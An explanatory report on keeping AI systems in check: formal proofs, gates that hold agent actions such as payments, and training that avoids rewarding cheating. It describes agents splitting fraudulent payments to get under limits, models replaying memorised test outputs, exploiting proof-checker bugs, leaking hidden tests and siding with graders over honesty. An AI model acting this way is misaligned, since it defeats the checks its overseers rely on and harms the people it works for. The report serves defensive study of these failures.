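The security specialist's main argument is that AI companies will train models heavily against Lean, because they want tasks with answers that a computer can check and formal proof is perhaps the best source of them. Such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. A model that learned to defeat both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring could probably fool people too. The specialist also points out that people are bad at spotting tricks in code written to mislead them, and that some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, which no proof about software covers.

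The Lean programmer replied that exploits tend to be brittle. A false proof may get past a kernel, but it must also look normal in every other way that Lean lets people examine it. The Collatz disproof fails one of the simplest of these tests. If someone writes its faulty definition back out as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's workings has to call certain distinctive functions, which reviewers can find with a text search. Because the export is inert, experts can study a suspicious proof for as long as they like without risking an attack on their tools.

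The programmer's argument is convincing for bugs in Lean, and it has become stronger since verified kernels arrived. But it depends partly on reviewers knowing where to look. The programmer accepted that a small exploit would be much harder to find in an enormous proof than in a short file, and the Riemann and Fermat proofs are each more than ten million lines long. Experts were also bound to be suspicious of a sudden disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which most mathematicians believe is true. A false proof of something everyone expects to be true would raise less suspicion.

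The programmer also admitted to having thought less about wrongly formalised statements, which seem the likelier way for the security specialist to win. Hansen's team reported the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work 28 days after its release. The mismatch wouldn't have counted for the bet, because the Lean proof itself appears to be sound, but it shows how long a discrepancy in meaning can last under intense public attention. The two bettors recommend treating each new definition in a formal proof as suspiciously as a new axiom.

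A proof about a water plant would attract far less attention than either of those results, and no crowd of volunteers would recompile it overnight. The engineer would also expect the theorem to be true, because the utility had asked for a safe program. Running five kernels costs the utility almost nothing. Its money is better spent on an outside reviewer with no stake in the answer, who would read the theorem's statement and definitions and try to think of a disastrous program that satisfies them.

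## Limiting which actions can be carried out

A proof about a pump program covers finished code that the engineer can examine before it runs. An AI *agent* acts through tools such as email or a bank account. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there may be no finished plan to prove anything about. The utility can instead hold each action until a check shows that the action follows a rule.

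### The parts of a gate

Suppose the utility lets an agent pay its suppliers, up to $10,000 a day. The utility could write this limit into the agent's instructions, but the agent might misread them, or someone might send it a message that leads it to ignore them. A gate between the agent and the bank is more dependable, and it needs five parts.

The *action language* is a form with spaces for a payee, an account and an amount, and the gate rejects anything that doesn't fit the form. The *rule* is that the day's payments must never total more than $10,000. The *recorded state* is the gate's own list of today's payments. The *checker* determines whether the next payment follows the rule. A separate *executor* makes the payment. Only the executor has the bank password, because an agent that also had it could skip the other four parts.

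Designers can easily leave out the recorded state. When Amazon launched a policy feature for agents in December 2025, its example was a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. A gate that applies this rule to each refund separately would allow four $900 refunds to the same customer. In August 2026, Amazon added Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of actions, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

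### Proving a payment for every possible fee

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea of proof-carrying code to single actions. People write a contract, a set of conditions that must hold at every moment, and they also model everything that could happen while each tool runs. The agent attaches a proof to every action it proposes. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

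Suppose the payments agent has already committed $6,500 today and proposes to pay $3,000. The bank adds a fee f, which the agent doesn't know in advance but which the model limits to $100. The agent has to prove that

6,500 + 3,000 + f ≤ 10,000 for every f from 0 to 100.

The left side is at most 9,600, so the proof is short. The Airlock records $3,100 as spent before it instructs the bank, so that a late charge can't push the real total above the recorded one.

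The proof must also hold for anything relevant that the agent can't see, and for changes that might occur while the Airlock is checking. The agent also has to show that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, an action that the model doesn't describe would pass, because no outcome in the model would break the rule.

Whoever checks the proof also writes the statement to be proved, as in Necula's scheme, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a system for submitting Lean proofs in which agents changed the notation to exploit differences between the intended statement and the one being checked.

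This design can allow useful work that a fixed rule for each action would block. For example, a family with €2,000 for three hotel nights could stay within budget by capping each night at €600. But the cap would block one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which cost only €1,900 in total. If the contract states only the total budget, the agent can book any combination it can prove is affordable.

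Doing nothing can also break a rule. Suppose an agent has a budget of $1,000 for computing jobs that cost $40 an hour and take half an hour to stop. If the gate waits until the bill reaches $1,000, the final bill will be $1,020. Ciliberto and colleagues include the cost of stopping in the contract, which reserves the last $20 so that the Airlock stops the jobs by the time the bill reaches $980. Similarly, if a pump keeps running for a while after it is switched off, the tank needs spare room for the extra water.

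### Checking that an action is consistent with the rules

Other designs don't require the agent to find a proof. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. The guardrail gives the solver the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules, and allows the action if some set of values satisfies them all.

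This can prove less than it appears to if the solver checks only whether a payment could be consistent with the limit. Suppose the agent proposes $3,450 instead of $3,000, which brings the day's total to $9,950 before the fee. The solver would accept the payment because it meets the limit when the fee is zero, even though a $100 fee would bring the total to $10,050, which is over the limit. The solver should instead search for a fee that breaks the limit. If none exists, the payment is within the limit for every fee in the model.

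The two questions have the same answer when an action can have only one result, as in the guardrail's formal model, which has no uncertain fees. An engineer buying such a guardrail for a real bank account or pump should find out which question it was designed to answer.

Wu and colleagues tested the guardrail on agents that tried to exceed a daily transfer limit of 500, either by splitting the money into small transfers or by changing the limit. The guardrail was 100% accurate for all five models that produced valid runs. A conventional access control that judged each transfer separately was only 50% accurate for four of the five. An AI judge's accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on the model.

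The perfect score is weak evidence that the solver would stop other attacks. Both tested attacks broke rules the researchers had written, so a correct solver was bound to stop them. Wu and colleagues describe the tests as illustrations of the mechanism, and acknowledge that an agent could exploit the gap left by any rule people forgot to write.

In a second test, the recorded state let the guardrail stop an agent from moving confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. In the sixth round the agent read the data, which the rules permitted, and the guardrail marked the session as having handled secrets. The guardrail then refused every attempt to switch to the public network, and the agent gave up after the twelfth round.

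### What the proof depends on

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their contract holds whatever the agent does, even if someone has hijacked it, and they supply a version of the theory that Lean can check. The result depends on seven assumptions. For the payments agent, the proof checker must be sound, and the Airlock must run as written. The contract must start with the day's total within the limit, and the Airlock must be able to keep it there between payments. The model must include everything the bank might do, and the ledger must match the real account. The agent must have no other way to reach the money, and staying within the rule must be enough to keep the utility safe.

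As with the gate on the water tank, the AI now searches against these assumptions instead. If the bank charges a $150 fee for foreign payments but the model allows for only $100, an agent that uses up its limit with a foreign payment will break the rule even though the proof is valid.

Some contracts also rely on human or AI judgement. In the paper's travel example, an AI model rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the agent may book only those that score at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock records each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again about the same evidence. The agent therefore can't repeat the question until it gets a high enough score, but it can still choose a hotel whose flattering description misleads the model.

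The design has no practical test results yet. Agents may fail to find a proof before the information it relies on goes out of date, and then they can't act. Ciliberto and colleagues want future tests to report completed tasks and refusals as well as violations, since a gate that blocked every action would have no violations.

### Certificates that a procedure was followed

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system for producing evidence that an agent had permission for what it did. A gateway approves or refuses each action, a separate component that holds the only credentials carries out the approved ones, and a recorder keeps every event in a log that reveals later changes. The system issues a certificate if the log shows that every effect had a valid approval and that refused actions had no effect.

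Such a certificate covers only what happened, not the other outcomes an action might have had. It could help an auditor identify who authorised a payment, but if a contract permits harmful payments, their certificates will still be valid. The certificate also depends on the log being complete, which is why only one component may hold the credentials.

Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials in which someone bypassed the gateway and 10,000 in which someone altered the log. The validator rejected all 20,000, as its design guarantees unless an attacker can forge signatures or break the cryptography. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds, which increased the time for one simple action by 66% and the time for a batch of 50 by 4%.

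An agent might also change a payment after approval, or use the same approval twice. To prevent both, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a design that ties each permission to one exact action and lets it work only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission produced exactly one payment. The design doesn't establish that the payment was what a person intended, that the supporting evidence was true, or that the agent couldn't bypass the gate.

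*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certificates that people could check without repeating the computation or seeing private data. The utility could then show its bank that a payment was within the limit without revealing its other payments. Gabbay notes that a certificate wouldn't show that the specification was the right one.

### Permitted payments that add up to a loss

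Suppose a fraudster sends the payments agent an invoice for $59,400 in the name of the utility's chlorine supplier, with a new account number. The agent treats the invoice as genuine and tries to pay it at once, but the gate blocks the payment because the amount is over the daily limit. The agent looks for another way to finish its task and finds that it can pay $9,900 a day for six days. Even with the largest fee, each day's total is exactly $10,000, so every payment has a valid proof.

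After six days the fraudster has all the money. The agent found what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy, without trying to defeat the limit. The rule didn't cover who received the money or how much the utility owed them. The limit did slow the loss, which would have helped if someone had been looking at the payments.

A better rule adds two conditions. The money must go to an account a person has confirmed with the supplier, and the total paid for an order can't exceed the amount a person approved for it. The gate keeps the records of confirmed accounts and approved amounts where the agent can't change them. The table shows the effect, assuming the agent makes no other payments on those days.

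| Proposed payment | Daily limit only | With the added conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 to the chlorine supplier's confirmed account, for an approved order | Allowed | Allowed |
| $9,900 a day for six days to the fraudster's account | Allowed | Refused on the first day |
| $4,000 on a Saturday night to a new dealer, for an urgent pump part | Allowed | Refused until someone confirms the account |
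| $9,000 to a confirmed supplier, for an approved order that never arrived | Allowed | Allowed |

The better rule blocks some useful work, such as buying the pump part. The utility could let the agent pay up to $4,000 a week to unconfirmed accounts, but a fraudster who took the full amount every week could then steal $208,000 a year. Having someone on call to confirm accounts would probably cost less.

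To catch the order that never arrived, the rule needs another condition, such as a delivery record, and someone then has to make sure that the record is true. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example, a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. They suggest that before anyone signs a contract, an AI should look for results that satisfy every clause but that nobody would want. The engineer could do this in a simulation by giving an AI the proposed rule and asking it to lose as much of the utility's money as possible without breaking the rule. People could then fix the gaps it finds before the rule is used.

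### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of Greenlight, a commercial service for limiting what agents can do. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that a language model drafts rules from documents and records the company chooses to supply, such as its procedures, security standards and logs of past tool use. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to find conflicting rules and routes by which an agent could reach resources outside its approved access.

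Greenlight, an AWS service for controlling AI agents, enforces rules from outside the agent. Before approving a rule, people can see which recorded actions it would have blocked. Greenlight also denies access to tools and network destinations unless someone has allowed it. The agent can neither see nor change the rules, according to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*. It could still learn something about them from refusals.

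Translating ordinary language into formal rules can introduce mistakes. For its earlier policy feature, AWS used automated reasoning to flag rules that were too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This catches some bad translations, but a rule can pass all three tests and still differ from what its author meant.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. To explain the need for this, he calculated that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance (more exactly, 37%) of completing 1,000 steps without one. But Greenlight can stop only errors that break a rule. If half the errors did so, and the agent recovered from every refusal, the chance of a run without harmful errors would rise to 61%.

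According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for AI services, said that Greenlight's proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. If Greenlight finds a sequence of actions that breaks a rule, it shows that sequence to the customer. Bice said that there is no silver bullet for AI safety and called safety a shared responsibility, in which AWS provides the service and customers choose the rules.

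Choosing the rules is a large share of the work. One of Bice's examples is an airline agent that must never leave a passenger stranded. Someone has to define "stranded" before a program can check that rule. If it means having no confirmed seat within 24 hours, the agent could comply by booking three flights with connections too short to make.

Greenlight can also infer rules from an agent's past behaviour and propose updates from its recent activity. This may reveal sensible habits that nobody wrote down, but it could also turn a bad habit into a rule. If the payments agent has been splitting large invoices for months, splitting will look normal in its logs. The person who approves the update needs to check why the agent acts that way, as well as whether the new rule fits the logs.

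The customer also has to test whether the controls work, because one provider may supply the infrastructure, the software that runs the agent and the controls on it. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made this point in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), and added that agents are harder to govern when they also work outside AWS. If the payments agent can log in to a supplier's website without going through the gate, Greenlight's rules won't apply there.

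### When nobody can prove an action safe

Many actions lack an adequate model, so nothing useful can be proved about them. For example, the engineer may be unable to prove that a new pump schedule won't damage old pipes. Other limits can still reduce the harm from a mistake.

The utility can favour steps that people can undo. It can keep the old pump program ready to run, or hold a payment for two days. A step is reversible in practice only if people will notice the problem and undo the step before the damage becomes permanent. Nobody can recall water that people have drunk, or a secret that the agent has emailed. Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one. Draining one tank for cleaning is harmless while the others are full, but draining them all leaves the town without water.

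A trial on one pump limits the damage, but it may not last long enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a faulty schedule has a 2% chance of causing visible trouble on any pump on any day. A week-long trial on one pump has only a 13% chance of exposing the fault, and it takes about 150 days to reach a 95% chance. Running the schedule on 12 pumps would reach 95% in less than two weeks, but it would put all 12 at risk. The engineer could start with one pump and add others gradually, as long as the town can manage without the pumps in the trial.

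Waiting periods are useful if someone uses the time to check the proposed action. Two days is enough time to phone the chlorine supplier and learn that it never sent the invoice, but if nobody reviews the queued actions, waiting only delays the loss. In an emergency, delay can cause harm, so the gate should let the agent move the plant into a known safe state immediately, for instance by closing a valve during a flood.

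The utility can also limit what the agent may output. Engineers could review 16 pump schedules and let the agent choose one each day, so they wouldn't need to build a filter that recognises every dangerous schedule. But 16 choices a day allow about 268 million possible weekly sequences, which nobody will have reviewed. If the order of schedules matters, perhaps because running two particular ones in a row would empty a tank, the gate also needs a rule about sequences.

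Limits on total use are simple to add, but each restricts only the kind of use it measures. AWS lets customers cap an agent's requests, the amount of text its model processes and the time it keeps connections open. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that any one of these caps alone would leave other ways to exhaust a service.

### Pressure to widen permissions

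One objection to all these limits is that competition will weaken them. Many organisations still have a person approve each of an agent's actions, which Computertrends describes as workable but hard to scale. Bice gives the example of an airline that makes 100,000 booking changes a day. If each approval took a minute, the airline would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. A competitor that stopped reviewing changes would save on salaries and serve customers faster, and other airlines might feel they had to do the same.

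Fast automatic checks largely remove that incentive. The solver in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' guardrail took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per decision, so it could check all 100,000 changes in 44 seconds, while the AI judge took about 15 seconds per decision. This comparison overstates the solver's advantage because its figure leaves out the time needed to turn the action into formulas, but an airline would still gain very little speed by switching such a check off.

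The harm from refusals is harder to reduce. When the gate blocks the urgent pump part, the utility loses a night's pumping, and a manager may respond by widening the rule. Each exception is reasonable by itself. But the agent keeps proposing whatever would help it finish its tasks, and people keep relaxing the rules that block it. Over several months, this amounts to a search for gaps in the rule, even though managers create the gaps.

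According to Observer, Garman has suggested that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and often fewer. This prevents the most extreme cases, but the same permissions can allow far more damage when an agent has them, because a clerk might make 20 payments a day while an agent could make thousands. The agent therefore needs limits on totals, such as payments per day, that were never set for the clerk.

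The utility can make exceptions expire after a week unless someone renews them, and give the decision to someone who isn't judged by how quickly the agent works. It can also repeat the simulated attack after every change to the rule. If a change raises the amount an AI could lose within the rules from $10,000 to $50,000, the manager can weigh that increase against the cost of another blocked Saturday-night payment.

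## Training an AI without teaching it to beat the check

The payments gate and the engineers who review pump programs produce thousands of verdicts a year. The vendor would like a copy because accepted and rejected work makes good training data. The next model would probably make fewer ordinary mistakes, but it would also have been trained on the results of the utility's own checks.

When an engineer checks a finished program, a false pass lets that one bad program through but doesn't change the model that wrote it. If the engineer also trains the model on the result, a false pass earns the same reward as a real success, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever produced the false pass.

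### A training loop with one trick in it

Suppose a model writes 10,000 pump programs, developers train it to imitate the ones that pass a test suite, and then they repeat the process. At first, 99% of the programs are genuine attempts. Half of these pass, and all that pass are correct. The remaining 1% use a trick, such as recognising the test recording and playing back memorised outputs. These programs always pass the tests but never work in a plant.

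In the first round, the suite accepts 4,950 correct programs and 100 fakes. If the utility just picks one accepted program, it has a 2% chance of getting a fake. If the developers train on the accepted programs instead, 2% of the next drafts use the trick. The trick passes twice as often as an honest attempt, so its odds double in every round.

| Rounds of training | Drafts that use the trick | Drafts that pass | Drafts that are correct |
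|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 38% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 4% |

Developers who watched only the pass rate would think that training was going well.

Real training would also improve the honest attempts. If they began to pass every time after round 5, the trick would stop spreading but stay at 24%, because both kinds of attempt would pass the test suite equally often. The trick also has to turn up by chance before training can reward it.

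The *Price equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of change. In this loop, it takes the form

change in a trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

where the covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward go together. In the first round it gives 0.00495 / 0.505, or about one percentage point, which matches the rise from 1% to 2%. The developers don't have to reward a trait deliberately for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated training in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common when it tended to accompany quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany poor actions.

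Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever parts of a network led to the rewarded action. Training could therefore strengthen a narrow habit of replaying one particular recording, or a broad motivation to do whatever the tests reward. Both produce the same pass rate, but only the broad motivation would carry over to checks that are new to the model.

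### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes an early case from 2017. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Some of its movements happened to look right from that angle, people approved them, and training made them more common, even though nobody had programmed the hand to deceive anyone.

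Krakovna and colleagues point out that such behaviour is a good sign if the aim is only to build better learning algorithms, since the algorithm has found a new way to earn reward. It is a problem if the aim is to get the ball picked up. A stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses, so a scoring rule can work for years and then fail on a better model.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models with reinforcement learning in four games with built-in loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or grade their own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

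### Models that side with their grader

A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader is right. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured how far its style followed the grader's preference. The preferences had to conflict because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's preference, models generalized that preference to everyone else. To test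 the method, the researchers also applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and it correctly identified that party.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

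Another test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate experiment, an open model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 points to 86 after training that rewarded cheating.

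This is good evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend on what it expects its grader to reward, but it comes mostly from one run of a 2025 model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. Olmo differs from o3 in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the original finding, but it counts against the idea that rewarding a model with automatic checks always has this effect.

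The habit may also be limited to situations that look like grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It cheated on other graded tasks but refused harmful requests as usual in ordinary conversations. It complied with such requests only when a prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. This result is less reassuring for the engineer than for most users, because the engineer's review may look a lot like a graded task.

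### Why varied training may not help

Developers often deal with a model's bad habit by training it on more varied tasks, so that a trick that works on one kind of task fails on the others. However, *Physics of RL* suggests that this variety can itself favour reward-seeking, which works on every kind of task. Separately, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

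Suppose a model earns 1,000 rewards in training. If all the tasks are pump programs, a trick for pump programs can earn all 1,000. If the tasks are split evenly among 100 kinds, a trick for one kind can earn only ten, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn all 1,000. *Physics of RL* found this pattern in a toy model, where enough variety in the tasks made reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even when it was very unlikely at first.

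But trying to do what people want also works on every kind of task if the graders are right. Suppose a model follows the developers' intentions in 99% of its attempts and the grader's preferences in 1%, and is equally skilled at both. If 10% of the graders reward the wrong thing, following the grader's preferences spreads to half of all attempts after about 44 rounds of the simple training loop. This takes about 227 rounds if only 2% of the graders reward the wrong thing, and it never happens if all of them are right.

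Training therefore doesn't have to teach a model to beat its checks, because the pressure to do so comes from the checks' errors. Redwood Research likewise says in *Fitness-Seekers* that it is far from certain that models will end up with motivations of this kind. But a large and varied training programme needs thousands of graders, and nearly all of them have to be right.

### How often current models cheat

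In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Several other models, including Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in at least 10% of runs.

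GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two strongest public models, so these results are hard to reconcile with the view that more capable systems must cheat more. They don't show why it cheats so rarely. Its developers may have fixed their training tasks or trained it not to cheat this way, or the model may have recognised some scenarios as tests. Gray Swan thinks the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities a day would cheat about six times a week.

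The rate may also be higher on harder work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when someone has blocked the easier routes. A model planning how to cut a plant's electricity use by a third could be in that position for days.

### Teaching to the test, or teaching reasons

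If a model does badly on a safety test, its developers can train it on similar cases until it does well, but its behavior may not improve outside the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. This improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits.

Training that was less like the test generalised more widely. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

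OpenAI found a similar effect by another method, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Researchers added to ordinary training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and reward hacking.

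These results are encouraging, but the evidence is again a set of scores. A model that had learned to satisfy graders could also do well on 44 benchmarks if it could detect what each one rewarded. Separate audits are better evidence because the model was never trained to pass them.

### Proof checkers as the reward

Developers could avoid many grading errors by rewarding models for proofs. David Dalrymple argued for this in ARIA's November 2025 interview about the Safeguarded AI programme. A program can pass a test suite by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case, so he argued that feedback from a trusted kernel, the small program that checks proofs, is much harder to hack.

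Critics reply that training will reward any flaw that remains. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion among Lean users, GasStationManager (2025) pointed to DeepSeek Prover V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. Some of its accepted proofs contained a command that asks Lean to suggest a next step but proves nothing. Jason Rute, another participant, explained that Lean could drop the theorem altogether, and the kernel would then report no errors because it had no theorem to check. Rute added that nobody had seen the model's reasoning and that it may have mistaken the command for a legitimate step. Training would have rewarded the proof whether or not the model had made that mistake.

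Rute didn't accept that such flaws will always exist. Little remains to attack if the trusted code is small and heavily inspected, and another tool confirms that the right theorem is still there and uses only permitted axioms. Comparator now does those checks, and Lean's kernels have become much stronger since 2025.

Dalrymple and Rute are right that an exploit in a kernel is much harder to find than a gap in a test suite. Once found, it would also spread much faster, because it would work on every theorem. Suppose a model proves a fifth of its training theorems honestly and finds a kernel exploit by chance in one attempt in a million. With 10,000 attempts, the exploit has a 1% chance of turning up. With ten million, it almost certainly turns up, and its odds then grow fivefold in every round of the simple loop, so that it makes up most of the model's attempts after nine rounds. The developers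 might never learn of it, since they would see only more proofs. The security specialist who bet that a flawed Lean proof would fool experts has noted that some of the soundness bugs OpenAI reported to Lean's developers may have been found this way, though people may have found them all deliberately.

Badly stated theorems are a more common problem. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 theorems, and 200 contain a mistake that makes them trivial to prove. A model that can prove only a tenth of the other 9,800 earns 980 rewards for real proofs and 200 for noticing mistakes, so 17% of its rewards come from the mistakes. Once it can prove nine-tenths of them, that share falls to 2%. The harder the theorems are for the model, the more it gains from looking for contradictory assumptions and badly chosen definitions.

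GasStationManager suggested adding *canaries*, statements known to be false, to the training set. If the checker accepted a proof of one, that would reveal a fault in the checker. Rute thought that a model might not try to prove an obviously false statement, so the canaries would have to look plausible. If developers discard every model that exploits the checker to prove a canary, they may be left with models that exploit it only on true theorems.

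Another idea was to have a second AI read each proof without using Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Both noticed the useless command in the DeepSeek proof, but they also rejected a different proof that had passed the proof checkers, because they couldn't follow its compressed steps. Using such readers to decide rewards would penalise some good proofs and encourage the AI being trained to find proofs that fool the readers. They are more useful for choosing which proofs people should examine.

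Rute also proposed using a fast checker during training and a slower, stricter one for final results. This saves computation, but the model learns from the weaker checker. Developers could run the strict checker on a random sample of accepted proofs in every round. If one accepted proof in 100 uses a trick that only the strict checker catches, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one.

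### Keeping some checks out of training

A *held-out* check is one developers never use as a training signal. In the simple loop, a new recording would expose the memorised outputs at once. Chang and Khan used a held-out check on a small scale when they scored their pump programs on recordings the model hadn't seen.

Holding a check out of training means developers give up useful training data. The check also becomes less reliable when developers use its results to decide which model to release. Even if no model trains on the check, the developers are searching against it by choosing a version that passes. Suppose each new version of a bad model has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers keep producing versions and release the first that passes, there is a 64% chance that they release a bad one within 20 versions.

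A held-out check that resembles the training check may add little. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. An AI judge that read the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. For the pump program, a physical model of the tank would probably be a more useful held-out check than another month of similar recordings.

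Tests are also hard to keep secret. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, according to Højmark and colleagues. A utility that lets a vendor submit programs repeatedly should therefore return as little information as it can from its final tests.

Even a secret test can become recognisable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that scenarios which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving them. It also reports that models which did better on one such evaluation tended to do better in real use, even though some of them often reasoned about being tested.

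In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to monitoring. They advise caution about training a model on a monitor's verdicts, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

The utility can treat its own verdicts similarly, sending the vendor recordings of the faults a rejected program caused but keeping the reviewers' notes to itself. The vendor will then take longer to learn what the engineers find hard to read, and some avoidable rejections will recur.

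### Repairing a check before using it again

When developers find a false pass, they can fix the check and continue training. In the simple loop, a repair after round 5 would end the trick immediately, because the 24% of drafts that use it would no longer be rewarded. If those five rounds had also taught the model to look for gaps in tests, it would keep looking for them after the repair.

It is safer to return to a version of the model from before the trick appeared, repair the check, and train again. This wastes the computing done since then and requires knowing when the trick began. Someone also has to look for other gaps of the same kind, because a hurried repair may block only the known example. The defences researchers tried for KataGo failed in this way.

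Developers can't fix gaps that nobody has found. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested whether a computer could choose a safer reward. The computer searched many reward functions and kept those that led simulated agents to do the intended task well. The researchers then gave the agents a free action that reset their internal needs. Agents with the chosen reward then did worse than agents rewarded only for the task. The action hadn't been available during the search, so the search couldn't screen out rewards with this weakness.

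Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the instructions instead of the check. Developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the tests, so that cheating doesn't also teach it to disobey. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects later. The tests also still pass the outputs they wrongly passed before.

### Approving each step instead of rewarding the result

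Some reward hacking takes several steps. Suppose an AI first writes the tests for a pump controller, then writes the controller, and earns a reward if the controller passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for the final reward, so the AI learns to write easy tests.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent this in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training adjusts the action at step t to increase the sum of present and future rewards,

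r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

MONA adjusts it to increase only

r(t) + a(t),

where a(t) is an overseer's approval of that step. The overseer can look ahead and approve the step because it seems likely to be useful later. But the AI gets no extra credit if the step turns out to make a later check easier to pass. In the pump example, an engineer would approve the tests for being thorough before seeing any controller, and the controller's later success wouldn't change that score.

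In one experiment, which closely resembled this example, a language model wrote tests and then code, and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. Ordinary training led to weaker tests and worse code, while MONA avoided this. In a second experiment, a model assessed loan applications in two steps, with a reward biased against foreign applicants. Ordinary training taught it to pass the applicant's nationality in coded form from the first step to the second, and MONA did not.

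The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected this. The agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push more of the others into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

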